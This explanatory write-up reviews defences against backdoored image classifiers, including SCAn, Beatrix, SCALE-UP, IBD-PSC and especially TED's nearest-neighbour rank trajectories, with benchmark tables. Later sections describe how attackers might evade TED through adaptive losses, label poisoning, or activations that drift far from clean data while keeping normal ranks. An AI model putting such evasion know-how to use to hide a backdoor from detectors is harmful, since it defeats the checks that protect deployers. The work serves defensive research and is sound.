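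At a 95% true positive rate, SCAn wrongly flagged 0.15% of clean classes on GTSRB under TaCT and none on CIFAR-10. Tang and colleagues also built a version that judges single inputs. It assigns each new image to one of the two groups in its predicted class, and flags the image if the class looks contaminated and the group contains fewer of the known clean images. This version had false positive rates of 0.32% and 0.47%. TaCT thus makes poisoned activations harder, but not impossible, to separate from clean ones.

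However, SCAn can only find a second group once it exists, and Tang and colleagues estimate that the input-level version needs to see about 50 attack images before it works reliably. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, point out that an impostor could get through a login system dozens of times before then. They also object to SCAn's statistics. SCAn assumes that features are normally distributed, but about 60% of those they tested in a network with a dynamic backdoor were not. And because both groups share the same variation, SCAn can only tell them apart by their averages, which an attacker might be able to bring closer together.

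### SCAn and Beatrix on SSDT

Mo and colleagues tested four detectors on SSDT, whose triggers also vary from image to image, and the results led them to develop TED. Each detector received 1,000 clean images and a threshold meant to flag 5% of images without a trigger. Flagging images at random at that rate would catch about 5% of poisoned inputs.

The first figure in each cell is the share of poisoned inputs that the detector caught, and the second is the share of harmless triggered images, from non-source classes, that it wrongly flagged.

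| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.5% / 4% | 0% / 7% | 0.5% / 4% |
| SentiNet | 2.75% / 4.5% | 6.75% / 5% | 5.25% / 5% |
| SCAn | 44% / 5% | 36.5% / 5% | 99.5% / 5% |
| Beatrix | 82.5% / 4.27% | 90% / 46.65% | 100% / 62.55% |

SentiNet did no better than chance, and STRIP did worse. SCAn missed more than half of the poisoned inputs on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Mo and colleagues attribute this to the averages of the two groups being closer together. But SCAn caught nearly all of the poisoned inputs on GTSRB, so their claim that SSDT defeats all existing detectors is too strong. A possible explanation, which nobody has tested on SSDT, is that traffic signs may fit SCAn's assumptions better because lighting and viewing angle affect different signs in similar ways, whereas birds and trucks vary in different ways.

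Ma and colleagues developed Beatrix for triggers that vary from image to image. It looks at how the parts of an activation occur together. A convolutional layer has many channels, each of which responds to one kind of pattern at different positions in the image. If a_ik is the response of channel i at position k, then the Gram matrix has the entries

G_ij = Σ_k a_ik · a_jk.

Suppose two channels respond with (2, 0) and (2, 0), so both react in the same place. Their entry in the Gram matrix is 4. If they respond with (2, 0) and (0, 2), the entry is 0, although each channel's average response is unchanged. The Gram matrix can therefore reveal changes that averages miss. Beatrix also computes Gram matrices after raising the responses to higher powers, which gives more weight to the strongest ones. It learns the usual values for clean images of each class and flags an input whose values are too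 far from those of its predicted class. In their own tests, Ma and colleagues report an F1 of 91.1% on dynamic backdoors, against 36.9% for the best earlier method.

On SSDT, Beatrix detected whether an image carried a trigger, but not whether the trigger worked. It caught most poisoned inputs, but it also flagged about half of the harmless triggered images on CIFAR-10 and nearly two thirds on GTSRB. It flagged only about 4% of images without a trigger. When Mo and colleagues plotted the Gram features of the GTSRB images, the harmless triggered images lay well apart from the clean ones.

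How much these alarms matter depends on the trigger. A lock that stopped every colleague wearing similar sunglasses would be a nuisance. But innocent people don't submit SSDT triggers, because the attacker's generator produces them. A company might want an alarm for such an input even if the backdoor did not activate. The test counts all these alarms as errors, which makes Beatrix look worse than it might be in practice.

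### SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC

More recent detectors exaggerate something, in the simplest case the image's brightness, and check whether the prediction changes. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) multiplies all pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, caps them at the maximum, and counts how many of the five new images keep the original label. If four do, the scaled prediction consistency is 0.8. Ordinary images soon turn into white blotches and lose their label, while images with a dominant trigger tend to keep theirs. The method needs only the predicted labels, so it also works on a web service that reveals nothing else.

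Brightening has an obvious limit, because pixels can't go above the maximum. A white trigger can disappear when its surroundings turn white too. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *IBD-PSC*, therefore leave the image alone and amplify the network instead. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which standardise each activation a and then rescale it:

b = γ · (a − mean) / (standard deviation) + β.

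IBD-PSC multiplies γ and β by 1.5 in the last few of these layers. It starts with just enough layers to make the network misclassify more than 60% of a small clean dataset, then makes four more versions, each with one more amplified layer. The suspicion score is the average confidence that the five altered networks give to the unaltered network's prediction. IBD-PSC flags the input if this score is above 0.9.

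Hou and colleagues give a theoretical reason for this. They model the activations of each class as a bell-shaped cloud. Amplification pushes activations far from the centre, where they are most likely to belong to the widest cloud. For example, if one cloud is three times as wide as another, a point six of the narrower cloud's widths from both centres is about three million times as likely to come from the wider one. They show that in a backdoored network the target class should have the widest cloud. Amplification therefore changes the labels of clean images to the target class, while poisoned inputs are already in that class and stay there.

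The proof that the target has the widest cloud depends on the trigger moving all or most activations into the target class. A source-specific trigger does this only for the source class, so the proof doesn't apply. The detector may still work, but there is no longer a reason to expect poisoned inputs to keep their label. SCALE-UP has the same problem. Brightening the administrator's photograph may wash out the face but leave the sunglasses visible, and the sunglasses alone don't activate the backdoor.

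In October 2025, Le and colleagues tested these detectors and STRIP on nine attacks. Four of the attacks are useful to compare. BadNets and IAD work on every class, while TaCT and SSDT work only on chosen ones. IAD and SSDT also vary the trigger from image to image. The figures are AUROC scores.

| Dataset and detector | BadNets | IAD | TaCT | SSDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP | 0.964 | 0.966 | 0.600 | 0.497 |
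| CIFAR-10, STRIP | 0.641 | 0.987 | 0.460 | 0.492 |
| CIFAR-10, IBD-PSC | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.834 | 0.485 |
| GTSRB, SCALE-UP | 0.903 | 0.897 | 0.497 | 0.510 |
| GTSRB, STRIP | 0.953 | 0.998 | 0.425 | 0.511 |
| GTSRB, IBD-PSC | 0.964 | 0.963 | 0.488 | 0.531 |

All three detectors handled IAD but did much worse on TaCT. This suggests that source dependence, rather than the changing triggers, is the main reason they fail on SSDT. But changing triggers can also hurt detection. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, Hou and colleagues measured only 0.528 for STRIP and 0.322 for SCALE-UP against IAD, while IBD-PSC scored 0.994.

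IBD-PSC averaged 0.888 over all nine attacks on CIFAR-10, well above SCALE-UP's 0.768 and STRIP's 0.691. But it scored 0.485 on SSDT, which is no better than guessing, and a defender who looked only at the average would miss this. On TinyImageNet, its SSDT score was even lower, at 0.335.

Papers differ on how well IBD-PSC detects TaCT on CIFAR-10. Hou and colleagues report 0.986, while Le and colleagues report 0.834. Both used the same type of network, and their results nearly agree for SCALE-UP (0.614 and 0.600) and STRIP (0.431 and 0.460). IBD-PSC may be more sensitive to details such as the number of cover samples. In the same test by Hou and colleagues, TeCo, another detector that alters images and checks whether the output stays steady, scored 1.000 on TaCT, so a consistency check can work on a source-specific attack, at least on one dataset.

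STRIP's results also vary between papers. In the CIFAR-10 test by Tang and colleagues, it had a false positive rate of 21.6% at a true positive rate of 95%. This implies an AUROC of at least 0.74, far above the values in the two later papers.

Most surprisingly, Guo and colleagues report that SCALE-UP scored 0.971 against a source-specific attack on CIFAR-10, exactly its score on BadNets. Two of the other detectors they tested also scored the same on both attacks. Their description of the attack doesn't mention cover samples, without which a trigger often works on other classes too, so the backdoor may not have been very source-specific. But STRIP's score fell from 0.989 on BadNets to 0.617 on this attack, which would be odd if the trigger had remained fully dominant.

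## How nearest-neighbour ranking detects poisoned inputs

A photograph of the administrator in sunglasses and an ordinary photograph of the chief executive look different, but the backdoored network gives the same answer for both. Their activations start far apart and end close together, so they must change in different ways as they pass through the layers. Mo and colleagues designed TED to detect this difference by following an input through the whole network. Detectors such as SCAn and Beatrix mostly examine the penultimate layer, where the two photographs are hardest to tell apart.

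Looking up nearest neighbours at every layer predates TED. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) describes a method that finds the k training inputs closest to a test input at each layer and uses their labels to judge how much to trust the network's prediction. TED uses a small clean validation set instead of the training data, which may be poisoned or unavailable. It also records how far down the list of neighbours the predicted class first appears, rather than the labels of the k nearest.

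### From activations to a rank trajectory

TED works as follows:

1. Pick m clean inputs at random from each of the c classes, which gives c × m validation inputs.
2. Run them through the network and store their activations at every chosen layer.
3. Run the test input x through the network, and note its predicted class and its activations at the same layers.
4. At each layer, sort all the validation inputs, whatever their class, by the distance between their activation and that of x.
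5. Go down the sorted list to the first input of the predicted class. Its position is the rank of x at that layer.
6. Write down the ranks in layer order. This list is the rank trajectory.
7. Flag x if its trajectory fits badly with those of clean inputs.

Step 4 is a global ranking, because it sorts all classes together and then keeps only the order. Le and colleagues give a compact definition of the rank. Let v_(1), v_(2), … be the validation inputs in order of their distance from x at layer l, and let y(v) be the true class of v. Then

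R_l(x) = min{ k : y(v_(k)) = f(x) },

and the trajectory over N layers is R(x) = (R_1(x), R_2(x), …, R_N(x)). The distance is Euclidean, the square root of the summed squared differences between two activations. The best possible rank is 1, though some plots count from 0. The worst is (c − 1) × m + 1, when every validation input from the other classes is closer than any from the predicted class.

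TED also computes a trajectory for each validation input to establish what normal trajectories look like. It leaves each input out of its own list of neighbours, because otherwise the input would be its own nearest neighbour and have rank 1 at every layer.

The definition only makes sense for a model that predicts classes. *TimeGuard* (2026) compares TED with other defences on time series forecasting, where models predict numbers, so it groups the data with k-means clustering and treats each group as a class.

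### An invented example

Suppose a face recognition system knows ten employees, and the defender has 20 clean photographs of each, 200 in total. The network has six layers. The ranks in this table are invented.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, no trigger | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Administrator in the sunglasses | 34 | 41 | 58 | 46 | 12 | 1 |
| Average of the 200 clean photographs | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
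| Standard deviation of the clean ranks | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The network identifies both photographs as the chief executive, so the rank for each is how far down the list the chief executive first appears. For the clean photograph, six pictures of other people come first at layer 1, perhaps because they have similar lighting. From layer 4 onwards, the nearest neighbour is always another picture of the chief executive.

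At layer 3, the 57 pictures closest to the poisoned photograph all show other people, and probably include most of the administrator's 20 pictures. The closest picture of the chief executive ranks 58th. By layer 6, the backdoor has taken effect and the nearest neighbour is a picture of the chief executive, so a detector that computed the rank only at the last layer would miss the attack.

If the 200 photographs were in random order, the first of the chief executive's 20 would appear on average at position 201/21, or about 10. A rank of 58 or more would occur less than once in a thousand shuffles. At layer 3, the poisoned photograph is therefore considerably further from the chief executive's pictures than a random ordering would suggest. This is because the administrator's own pictures and others like them occupy the top of the list.

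Poisoning shows more clearly in the rank when there are more validation inputs per person. With m pictures per person, if all of the administrator's come before any of the chief executive's, the rank is at least m + 1. For 20 pictures per person, that is at least 21, about twice the average for a random order. For two per person, it is at least 3, while the average for a random order is 7, so a rank of 3 could come from a poisoned photograph or from a clean one with an unusual background.

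### Why ranks instead of distances

Mo and colleagues use ranks because distances are not comparable between layers with different numbers of outputs. For this reason, they rejected the simpler option of recording the distance to the nearest clean input of the predicted class at each layer. For example, if two activations differ by 0.1 in every output, they are 10 apart in a layer with 10,000 outputs but 1 apart in a layer with 100. Ranks don't have this problem because they depend only on the order of the distances. Multiplying every activation in a layer by ten makes all the distances ten times larger but leaves their order unchanged.

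A defender can also put distances on a common scale by dividing each layer's distances by their usual spread, which weakens this argument. TED's last step, described below, normally rescales the ranks in the same way.

A better argument for ranks is that they tolerate unusual but innocent inputs. A badly lit photograph of the chief executive may be far from every validation photograph, so a distance limit could flag it, but its rank stays low as long as the nearest validation photographs still show the chief executive. The drawback is that the rank does not measure how far away those photographs are.

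### Comparing a trajectory with clean ones

A single high rank is weak evidence, especially in an early layer, where clean ranks vary a lot. TED therefore applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the whole trajectory. *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) describes PCA as a way to reduce a dataset's dimensions while losing as little information as possible. PCA replaces the original variables with new, uncorrelated ones, each chosen in turn to capture as much of the remaining variance as possible.

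Suppose there are only two layers, and we plot each clean trajectory as a point, with its rank at layer 1 on one axis and its rank at layer 2 on the other. Photographs with a poor rank at one layer will often have a poor rank at the other, so the points form a long, thin cloud along a diagonal. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and the second is at right angles to it. A trajectory far from the centre along the cloud is a stronger case of ordinary variation, but one the same distance off to the side has a combination of ranks that clean photographs rarely have.

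Le and colleagues turn this into a score by keeping only the K main components and measuring what they fail to reproduce. If z is a trajectory minus the average clean trajectory, and the columns of the matrix U_K are the components, then

e(x) = ‖z − U_K U_Kᵀ z‖².

In the two-layer case with K = 1 and a cloud at 45 degrees, a trajectory that is 4 above average at both layers has z = (4, 4). The main component reproduces it exactly, so the error is 0. A trajectory with z = (4, −4) is just as far from the average, but the main component reproduces none of it, so the error is 4² + 4² = 32.

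The original TED calculates its score differently, using a detector from the PyOD software library. The detector, given in Zhao's *Source code for pyod.models.pca*, first standardises each layer by subtracting the average clean rank and dividing by the standard deviation. By default it keeps all the components, which would reproduce any trajectory perfectly and make the error above useless. Instead, it adds up the trajectory's distances from the components, giving more weight to those along which clean data vary little.

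The code measures each distance to the tip of a component, which is an arrow of length 1, rather than to the line along it. For a trajectory many standard deviations from normal, the distances to all the tips are nearly the same, and the weights hardly change the result. With the default settings, a strong outlier's score therefore depends mostly on how far its standardised trajectory is from the average, and very little on its direction.

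In the invented example, the poisoned photograph's rank at layer 4 is (46 − 2)/2 = 22 standard deviations above average. Its rank at layer 1 is only 3.7 standard deviations above average, because clean ranks vary more there. Across all six layers combined, the poisoned trajectory is about 29 units from the average and the clean one is about 1 unit away. A typical clean trajectory would be about 2.4 units away.

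The defender also chooses α, the share of clean inputs that TED may reject. PyOD sets the threshold so that this share of the validation trajectories scores above it. With 200 validation inputs and α = 5%, ten of them score above the threshold. TED will therefore reject about 5% of clean inputs even if the network has no backdoor.

### Why this should catch source-specific backdoors

A trigger usually changes the shapes and textures in an image very little, so Mo and colleagues expect a poisoned input to start among clean inputs from its source class and move to the target class only in the later layers. TED measures closeness to the predicted class, which for a poisoned input is the target class, so the ranks should be high at first and fall near the end. A clean input should be close to its predicted class from the early layers onward, so its ranks should be low and fairly steady.

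None of this requires the trigger to be dominant. If anything, TED should detect a source-specific backdoor more easily than an ordinary one. A network with an ordinary backdoor could in principle discard information about the face from an early layer onwards, but one with a source-specific backdoor has to keep that information at least until it combines it with the sunglasses. The cover samples that defeat STRIP and Neural Cleanse may therefore help to keep the poisoned photograph close to the administrator's other photographs through more layers. This is only a plausible argument, because the network need not keep the information in a form that affects the nearest neighbours.

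Triggered images from other classes should also pass. In the early layers, an image of a colleague wearing the sunglasses resembles other images of that colleague, and the network still identifies the colleague correctly at the end, so the predicted class is the right one to compare against at every layer.

By the same reasoning, the method should have two weaknesses. First, if the source and target classes look alike, such as two speed-limit signs, a poisoned input may be close to the target class from the beginning. Second, a clean photograph that the network misidentifies can look like an attack, because it also starts near its true class and ends near another, with high ranks along the way.

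Misclassified clean inputs can also affect the threshold, because TED uses the predicted class for validation inputs too. If the network misclassifies some of them, their uneven trajectories become part of the standard for normal behaviour. This matters little for a network that is right 99% of the time, but if a network mislabels a third of clean inputs, many of the trajectories in that standard would resemble those of poisoned inputs.

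### Results on SSDT

Mo and colleagues tested TED on SSDT with the same 4,000 images per dataset as the other detectors. They used 20 clean images per class on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1,000 in total on GTSRB, or about 23 per class. They set the target false-alarm rate, α, to 5%.

| Share of images that TED flagged | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned inputs | 100% | 100% | 100% |
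| Harmless triggered images from other classes | 1.30% | 4.00% | 0.90% |
| Images without a trigger | 5.00% | 5.50% | 4.59% |

TED detected every poisoned input and, unlike Beatrix, flagged few harmless images that contained the trigger. It also evaluates each input separately, so unlike SCAn, it doesn't need to process many inputs before it becomes effective.

The MNIST result is a little surprising because two numbers per trajectory, one from each of the network's two convolutional layers, were enough for TED to separate every poisoned digit. The trajectories for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB had 17 numbers.

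Half of the test images were poisoned, so TED's precision would be much lower in real use, where attacks are rarer. Lowering α reduces false alarms but causes TED to miss some more attacks. With α between 1% and 5%, TED still caught more than 92.5% of poisoned inputs on all three datasets.

On CIFAR-10, Mo and colleagues also tried flagging an input only if its score was more than four standard deviations above the clean average. With this rule, TED caught 92.4% of poisoned inputs on the backdoored network and wrongly flagged 0.7% of inputs on a network without a backdoor. This setting is probably better than the default for a defender who doesn't know whether a network has a backdoor.

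Two further tests used more complex pictures and 200 clean images per class. The AUROC was 0.997 on 100 classes from ImageNet and 0.930 on PubFig, a collection of 83 people's faces. The face result is still good but clearly worse, which matters because attackers have the most obvious reason to pick a single source class in face recognition. An office using face recognition would also rarely have 200 clean, labelled photographs of every employee.

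In another experiment, the team fitted TED on images from ten ImageNet classes and tested it on ten others. It caught 93.5% of poisoned inputs with a false positive rate of 3.5%, which suggests that clean trajectories are similar across classes.

### Which layers to use

By default, TED takes its activations from the convolutional layers. Mo and colleagues tested how much this choice matters on CIFAR-10 by also taking activations from ReLU layers, which replace negative values with zero, and linear layers, which compute each output from all their inputs. The figures are AUROC scores.

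| Attack and network | Convolutional only | With ReLU | With ReLU and linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSDT, 18-layer network | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Composite attack, 18-layer network | 0.949 | 0.977 | 0.985 |
| Composite attack, 4-layer network | 0.742 | 0.947 | 0.985 |

The extra layers made no difference for SSDT, but TED needed them to work well on the small network. Mo and colleagues suggest that convolutional layers in shallow networks don't learn very good features, so the neighbours they produce are less informative. They recommend using every layer when the network is shallow.

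TED can detect poisoned inputs using only some of a deep network's layers. With a random subset of the convolutional layers, its accuracy against SSDT mostly stayed above 90%, and its precision stayed above 95%. Using fewer layers also saves computation, because TED compares each test input with every validation input at each layer.

### Attackers who know about TED

An attacker who controls the training run could try to train the network so that poisoned inputs have normal trajectories. The attacker can't do this by adding the ranks directly to the loss function, because training adjusts weights by following gradients, and ranks don't provide a usable one. A small change in an activation usually leaves the order of its neighbours unchanged, and when two neighbours do swap places, their ranks jump.

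Mo and colleagues therefore tried three substitutes, each added to the normal backdoor loss with equal weight:

- **Nearest-neighbour loss.** For each poisoned input, let d_T be the distance to the nearest activation of the target class and d_O the distance to the nearest activation of any other class. The penalty is max(0, d_T − d_O). If these distances are 5 and 3, the penalty is 2. It reaches zero once the nearest neighbour belongs to the target class, which is the same as having rank 1.
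- **Centroid loss.** The penalty is the distance in the penultimate layer between the poisoned activation and the centre of the target class.
- **Early-layer loss.** The penalty is the distance between poisoned activations and clean target-class activations after the first few layers.

They tested these on MNIST with an 18-layer network and 2% poisoned data. After 10,000 training steps, accuracy and attack success rate were both above 99%, so the added losses had not broken the backdoor. TED still caught all the poisoned inputs, with an AUROC of 0.99. With the early-layer loss, the trajectories were still abnormal in the middle layers.

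The experiment is too narrow to support Mo and colleagues' conclusion that none of the three losses can really hide the difference between poisoned and clean trajectories. The centroid loss acts on the penultimate layer, where a successful backdoor already brings poisoned inputs close to the target class. The early-layer loss doesn't act on the middle layers, and the paper doesn't specify the layers for the nearest-neighbour loss. A more demanding test would apply a penalty at every layer that TED examines, try several weights for that penalty, and use a harder dataset than handwritten digits. In *TED-LaST*, Mo and colleagues later described TED as vulnerable to attacks that adapt to it.

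The team also tried changing the training data instead of the loss. They relabelled some clean images from the source class as the target class, as if labelling ordinary photographs of the administrator as the chief executive. They expected these images to gather around the poisoned ones and make the poisoned images' neighbourhood look normal. The relabelling may also raise the threshold, because the trajectories of the administrator's validation photographs become uneven if the network starts to misidentify them.

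TED caught every poisoned input until the share of relabelled images passed 20%. At 50%, it caught only half, while the backdoor still worked 99.5% of the time. Mo and colleagues describe this as no better than random guessing, although flagging 5% of inputs at random would catch far fewer. But the network's accuracy on the affected class had also dropped to 50% by then, so a buyer who tested the model would probably notice.

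They add that existing methods can easily find mislabelled data when more than 20% of a class has the wrong label. A company that downloads a finished model can't use those methods and would have to rely on the drop in accuracy, which is smaller at 25% or 30% than at 50%.

TED depends on poisoned inputs following a very different path from clean inputs of the target class. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that it would fail against an attack that kept poisoned activations inside the "open balls" of clean target-class inputs, meaning within some chosen distance of them, throughout the network while the backdoor still worked. But a poisoned input can get a low rank without staying that close. A clean target-class input only has to be nearer to it than the validation inputs of other classes are, even if all of them are far away.

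## How an activation far from clean data can still rank as a near neighbour

A rank records the order of the distances between a test input and the validation inputs, but not their size. If the nearest validation photograph shows the chief executive, the rank is 1, however far away that photograph is. An activation can therefore move far from all the clean data without changing its rank, if it moves in a suitable direction.

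### Moving at right angles to the validation inputs

The reason is elementary geometry and has nothing to do with backdoors in particular. At any one layer, the validation activations are points that together span a flat space. Two points span a line, three span a plane, and n points span at most n − 1 dimensions. Take an activation z in that space and move it a distance r in a direction u at right angles to the space. By Pythagoras' theorem, its new distance from any validation activation v satisfies

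‖z + r·u − v‖² = ‖z − v‖² + r².

Every squared distance grows by the same r², so the validation inputs stay in the same order from nearest to farthest, and the rank is the same for any value of r.

For example, suppose a layer has only two outputs, so each activation is a point on a plane. The defender has two validation inputs from the target class, at (0, 0) and (1, 0), and two from the source class, at (10, 0) and (11, 0). The table gives the distances from two test inputs that the network assigns to the target class.

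| Validation input | Distance from (0.4, 0) | Distance from (0.4, 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Target, (0, 0) | 0.40 | 50.00 |
| Target, (1, 0) | 0.60 | 50.00 |
| Source, (10, 0) | 9.60 | 50.91 |
| Source, (11, 0) | 10.60 | 51.11 |

Both test inputs have rank 1, although the second is about 125 times farther from its nearest neighbour.

Being far away does not guarantee a low rank, however. An input at (10.4, 50) is just as far from the validation inputs, but the two source inputs come first in its list, so its rank is 3. An input at (10.4, 0) has the same rank, because the rank depends only on the activation's projection onto the line of validation inputs. A poisoned input gets a low rank when its projection is closer to the target class than to the others.

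An activation can also be far from the clean data while staying on the line. An activation at (−1000, 0) still has rank 1 because the target class is at that end of the line. Ranks would therefore remain insensitive to distance even if the validation set were large enough to span every dimension.

Mo and colleagues considered distances before they settled on ranks. They expected a clean input to have another clean input of its predicted class within a small radius at every layer. They argue that if an input's nearest neighbour in its predicted class becomes more distant, the input must be shifting away from that class. Their argument is reasonable, but the rank reflects the shift only if inputs of other classes do not become more distant by a similar amount.

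The trigger-only neurons that Gu and colleagues found in a traffic-sign network suggest how this could happen in practice. If such neurons output zero for every validation image, any activity in them is at right angles to the space spanned by those images. A triggered image that raises one of them to 30 adds 900 to its squared distance from every validation image, which leaves the order of those distances unchanged. The trigger can still change the rank through other neurons, but the neurons that respond most specifically to it don't affect the rank at that layer.

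### Few validation inputs in many dimensions

With fewer validation inputs, an activation can move in more directions without changing its rank. A defender with five images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes has 50 points, which span at most 49 dimensions. In the usual CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, an early layer has 64 channels with 32 × 32 positions each, or 65,536 outputs. At least 65,487 dimensions are therefore at right angles to those spanned by the defender's points.

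If an activation moves in a random direction, only a small part of the movement lies within the space that the validation inputs span. The table shows the average share of the movement's squared length that lies within this space.

| Validation inputs | Dimensions spanned | Early layer, 65,536 outputs | Penultimate layer, 512 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (2 per class) | 19 | 0.03% | 3.7% |
| 50 (5 per class) | 49 | 0.07% | 9.6% |
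| 200 (20 per class) | 199 | 0.30% | 39% |

A backdoor doesn't move activations in random directions, so these figures only indicate how much room there is for the problem. But they suggest that it is worst in wide early layers.

The worked example puts the clean input exactly on the line, but real clean test inputs lie partly outside the span of the validation inputs. A new photograph of the chief executive has its own lighting, pose and background, which no combination of 50 stored photographs reproduces exactly. If the 65,536 outputs varied independently, more than 99.9% of the squared difference between a new clean image and the average would lie outside the span.

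A fairer comparison would put the clean inputs at heights of, say, 45 to 55. A poisoned input at height 50 would look normal by both rank and distance, while one at height 90 would look normal only by rank. So measuring distance helps only if poisoned inputs lie farther out than clean ones.

Le and colleagues report that a clean input is about as far from its nearest neighbour as clean inputs are from each other, while poisoned inputs tend to be farther from theirs. They support this with detection scores against the Blend attack at different distance limits, but do not publish the distances.

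### Distance concentration

Le and colleagues partly blame TED's failures on distance concentration, the tendency of distances in high-dimensional spaces to become nearly equal. A squared distance is a sum with one term per dimension. If the terms are independent and each has an average and standard deviation of 1, the sum in 100 dimensions averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10, or 10% of the average. In 10,000 dimensions, it averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of 100, or 1% of the average.

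Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved a more general result that doesn't require independent dimensions. Let D be the distance from a query point to a random data point, and let D_min and D_max be the distances to the nearest and farthest of a fixed number of data points. If the variance of Dᵖ / E[Dᵖ] goes to zero for some positive p as the number of dimensions grows, then for every ε > 0

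P[ D_max ≤ (1 + ε) · D_min ] → 1.

In other words, the farthest point eventually becomes hardly any farther away than the nearest one.

They also measured how quickly this happens, using a million random points spread evenly over a cube and averaging over 1,000 queries. The farthest point was about ten million times as far from the query as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions. Data with correlations between all the dimensions behaved almost the same way.

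However, concentration does not by itself change the order of the distances. In the worked example, from the input at (0.4, 0), the farthest validation input is 26.5 times as far away as the nearest. From the input at (0.4, 50), it is only 1.02 times as far, but the validation inputs are in the same order of distance. The example has only two dimensions, so a distant activation can have a normal rank without any high-dimensional effect.

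Concentration makes the order fragile. Suppose the source input at (10, 0) were at (10, 2) instead. This changes almost nothing for the test input at (0.4, 0), but the source input is now only 48.95 away from the test input at (0.4, 50) and becomes its nearest neighbour, so the rank rises from 1 to 2. From far away, a difference of 2 units in the direction of the test input outweighs a difference of nearly 10 units at right angles to it. The ranks of distant activations may therefore depend on small chance differences in which validation images are chosen, which can make an attack either easier or harder to detect.

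Beyer and colleagues describe two situations in which nearest neighbours remain meaningful, and both may apply to neural networks. The first is when the data has few underlying dimensions. When they generated points on a two-dimensional plane inside a space with up to 100 dimensions, distances behaved as they would in one or two dimensions. The second is when the data forms well-separated clusters and the query falls inside one of them. The later layers of a classifier tend to produce such clusters, one per class.

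The second exception does not cover a query that falls outside every cluster, such as a poisoned activation far from all the clean data. Beyer and colleagues point out that their theorem then applies to the choice of nearest cluster, which becomes as doubtful as the choice of nearest point was before. TED may therefore find meaningful neighbours for clean inputs but nearly arbitrary ones for the poisoned inputs it is supposed to catch.

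### Hubness

Another high-dimensional effect does influence which points rank first. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) studied how often each point in a dataset appears among the k nearest neighbours of the others. The average is always k, but in high dimensions a few points, called hubs, appear far more often, while many others, called antihubs, appear rarely or never.

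They generated 10,000 random points, counted how often each was one of another point's five nearest neighbours, and calculated the skewness of the counts. Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and large when a few values are far above the rest.

| Dimensions | Evenly distributed data | Normally distributed data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 1.54 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 5.45 | 19.21 |

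Hubs arise because some points are closer to the centre of the data than others, and a point near the centre is closer on average to everything else. This is true in any number of dimensions, but the advantage grows with the number of dimensions. With normally distributed data in 100 dimensions, a typical point is about 10 units from the centre, and one that is two standard deviations closer is about 8.6 units away. Their average distances to other points are 14.1 and 13.1. This gap of 1 unit is larger than the usual variation in the distances from either point, which is about 0.85. In three dimensions, the same gap is 0.6, which is smaller than the usual variation. Radovanović and colleagues proved that the gap keeps growing once the number of dimensions is large enough.

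*GICDM* (2026) describes two ways to measure the effect: the share of points that are never among any other point's nearest neighbours, and how much more often than average the most frequent 1% appear as neighbours. Both increase with dimension in normally distributed data.

Hubs affect TED's ranks most when they belong to the target class, because a single hub photograph of the chief executive could lower the rank of a poisoned input from 58 to 1. A hub from another class takes up only one place in the list, so it raises the rank by at most 1.

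It is unclear how much hubness contributes to TED's failures in practice, and Le and colleagues don't include it in their explanation. The 65,536 outputs of an early layer probably make the problem look worse than it is, because hubness depends more on how many independent ways the data vary than on how many numbers describe each point. Across 50 real datasets, Radovanović and colleagues found that skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of dimensions and 0.80 with an estimate of the number of underlying dimensions. In clustered data, hubs tend to sit near the centres of their own clusters. A hub in the chief executive's class is therefore more likely to be a near neighbour of photographs of other people in the early layers, where the classes still overlap.

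Radovanović and colleagues note that hubness does not occur when neighbours are defined as points within a fixed distance of each other. This is a minor further reason to combine ranks with a distance limit.

### Do poisoned activations drift away and return?

The geometry shows that a distant activation can have a normal rank, but not that backdoors produce such activations. Le and colleagues argue that they do. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the Trojan attack and plotted the activations from four of its layers. They describe four phases:

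1. Clean and poisoned activations lie together, and their ranks look alike.
2. Poisoned activations begin to leave the region of the clean ones. Their ranks fluctuate but don't separate them.
3. Most poisoned activations are outside the region but still have the best possible rank.
4. The poisoned activations rejoin the clean ones.

The ranks in the third phase are relevant evidence, but the rest of the account depends on plots that Le and colleagues made with UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. No flat picture can preserve every distance in such data, since even four points that are all equally far from each other cannot be drawn that way in two dimensions. Le and colleagues therefore overstate what UMAP does when they say it "faithfully preserves" both local neighbourhoods and global structure.

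UMAP is also a particularly poor way to show that an activation is far from its neighbours. It first links each point i to its nearest neighbours j with a strength of

exp( −(d_ij − ρ_i) / σ_i ),

where d_ij is the distance between the two points, ρ_i is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, and σ_i is a scale that UMAP adjusts for each point. It then arranges the points on the page so that strongly linked ones are close together. Because the formula subtracts ρ_i, the link to the nearest neighbour always has strength 1, regardless of the distance. In the worked example, the inputs at heights 0 and 50 would both have a full-strength link to (0, 0). UMAP thus discards much of the same information as a rank does.

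A poisoned activation that appears next to clean ones in a UMAP plot may be far from them. UMAP can also draw poisoned activations as a separate cluster when their real distance from clean ones is small, if the poisoned activations are each other's nearest neighbours. The plots fit the drift-and-return account, but they are weak evidence for both the drift and the return.

A backdoor can work even if the poisoned activations never return to the region of clean target-class activations, although the network gives both the same label. The last layer only computes a weighted sum of the penultimate activation for each class. With ten classes, the ten weight vectors span at most ten of the 512 dimensions. An activation can move any distance at right angles to those vectors without changing any class score.

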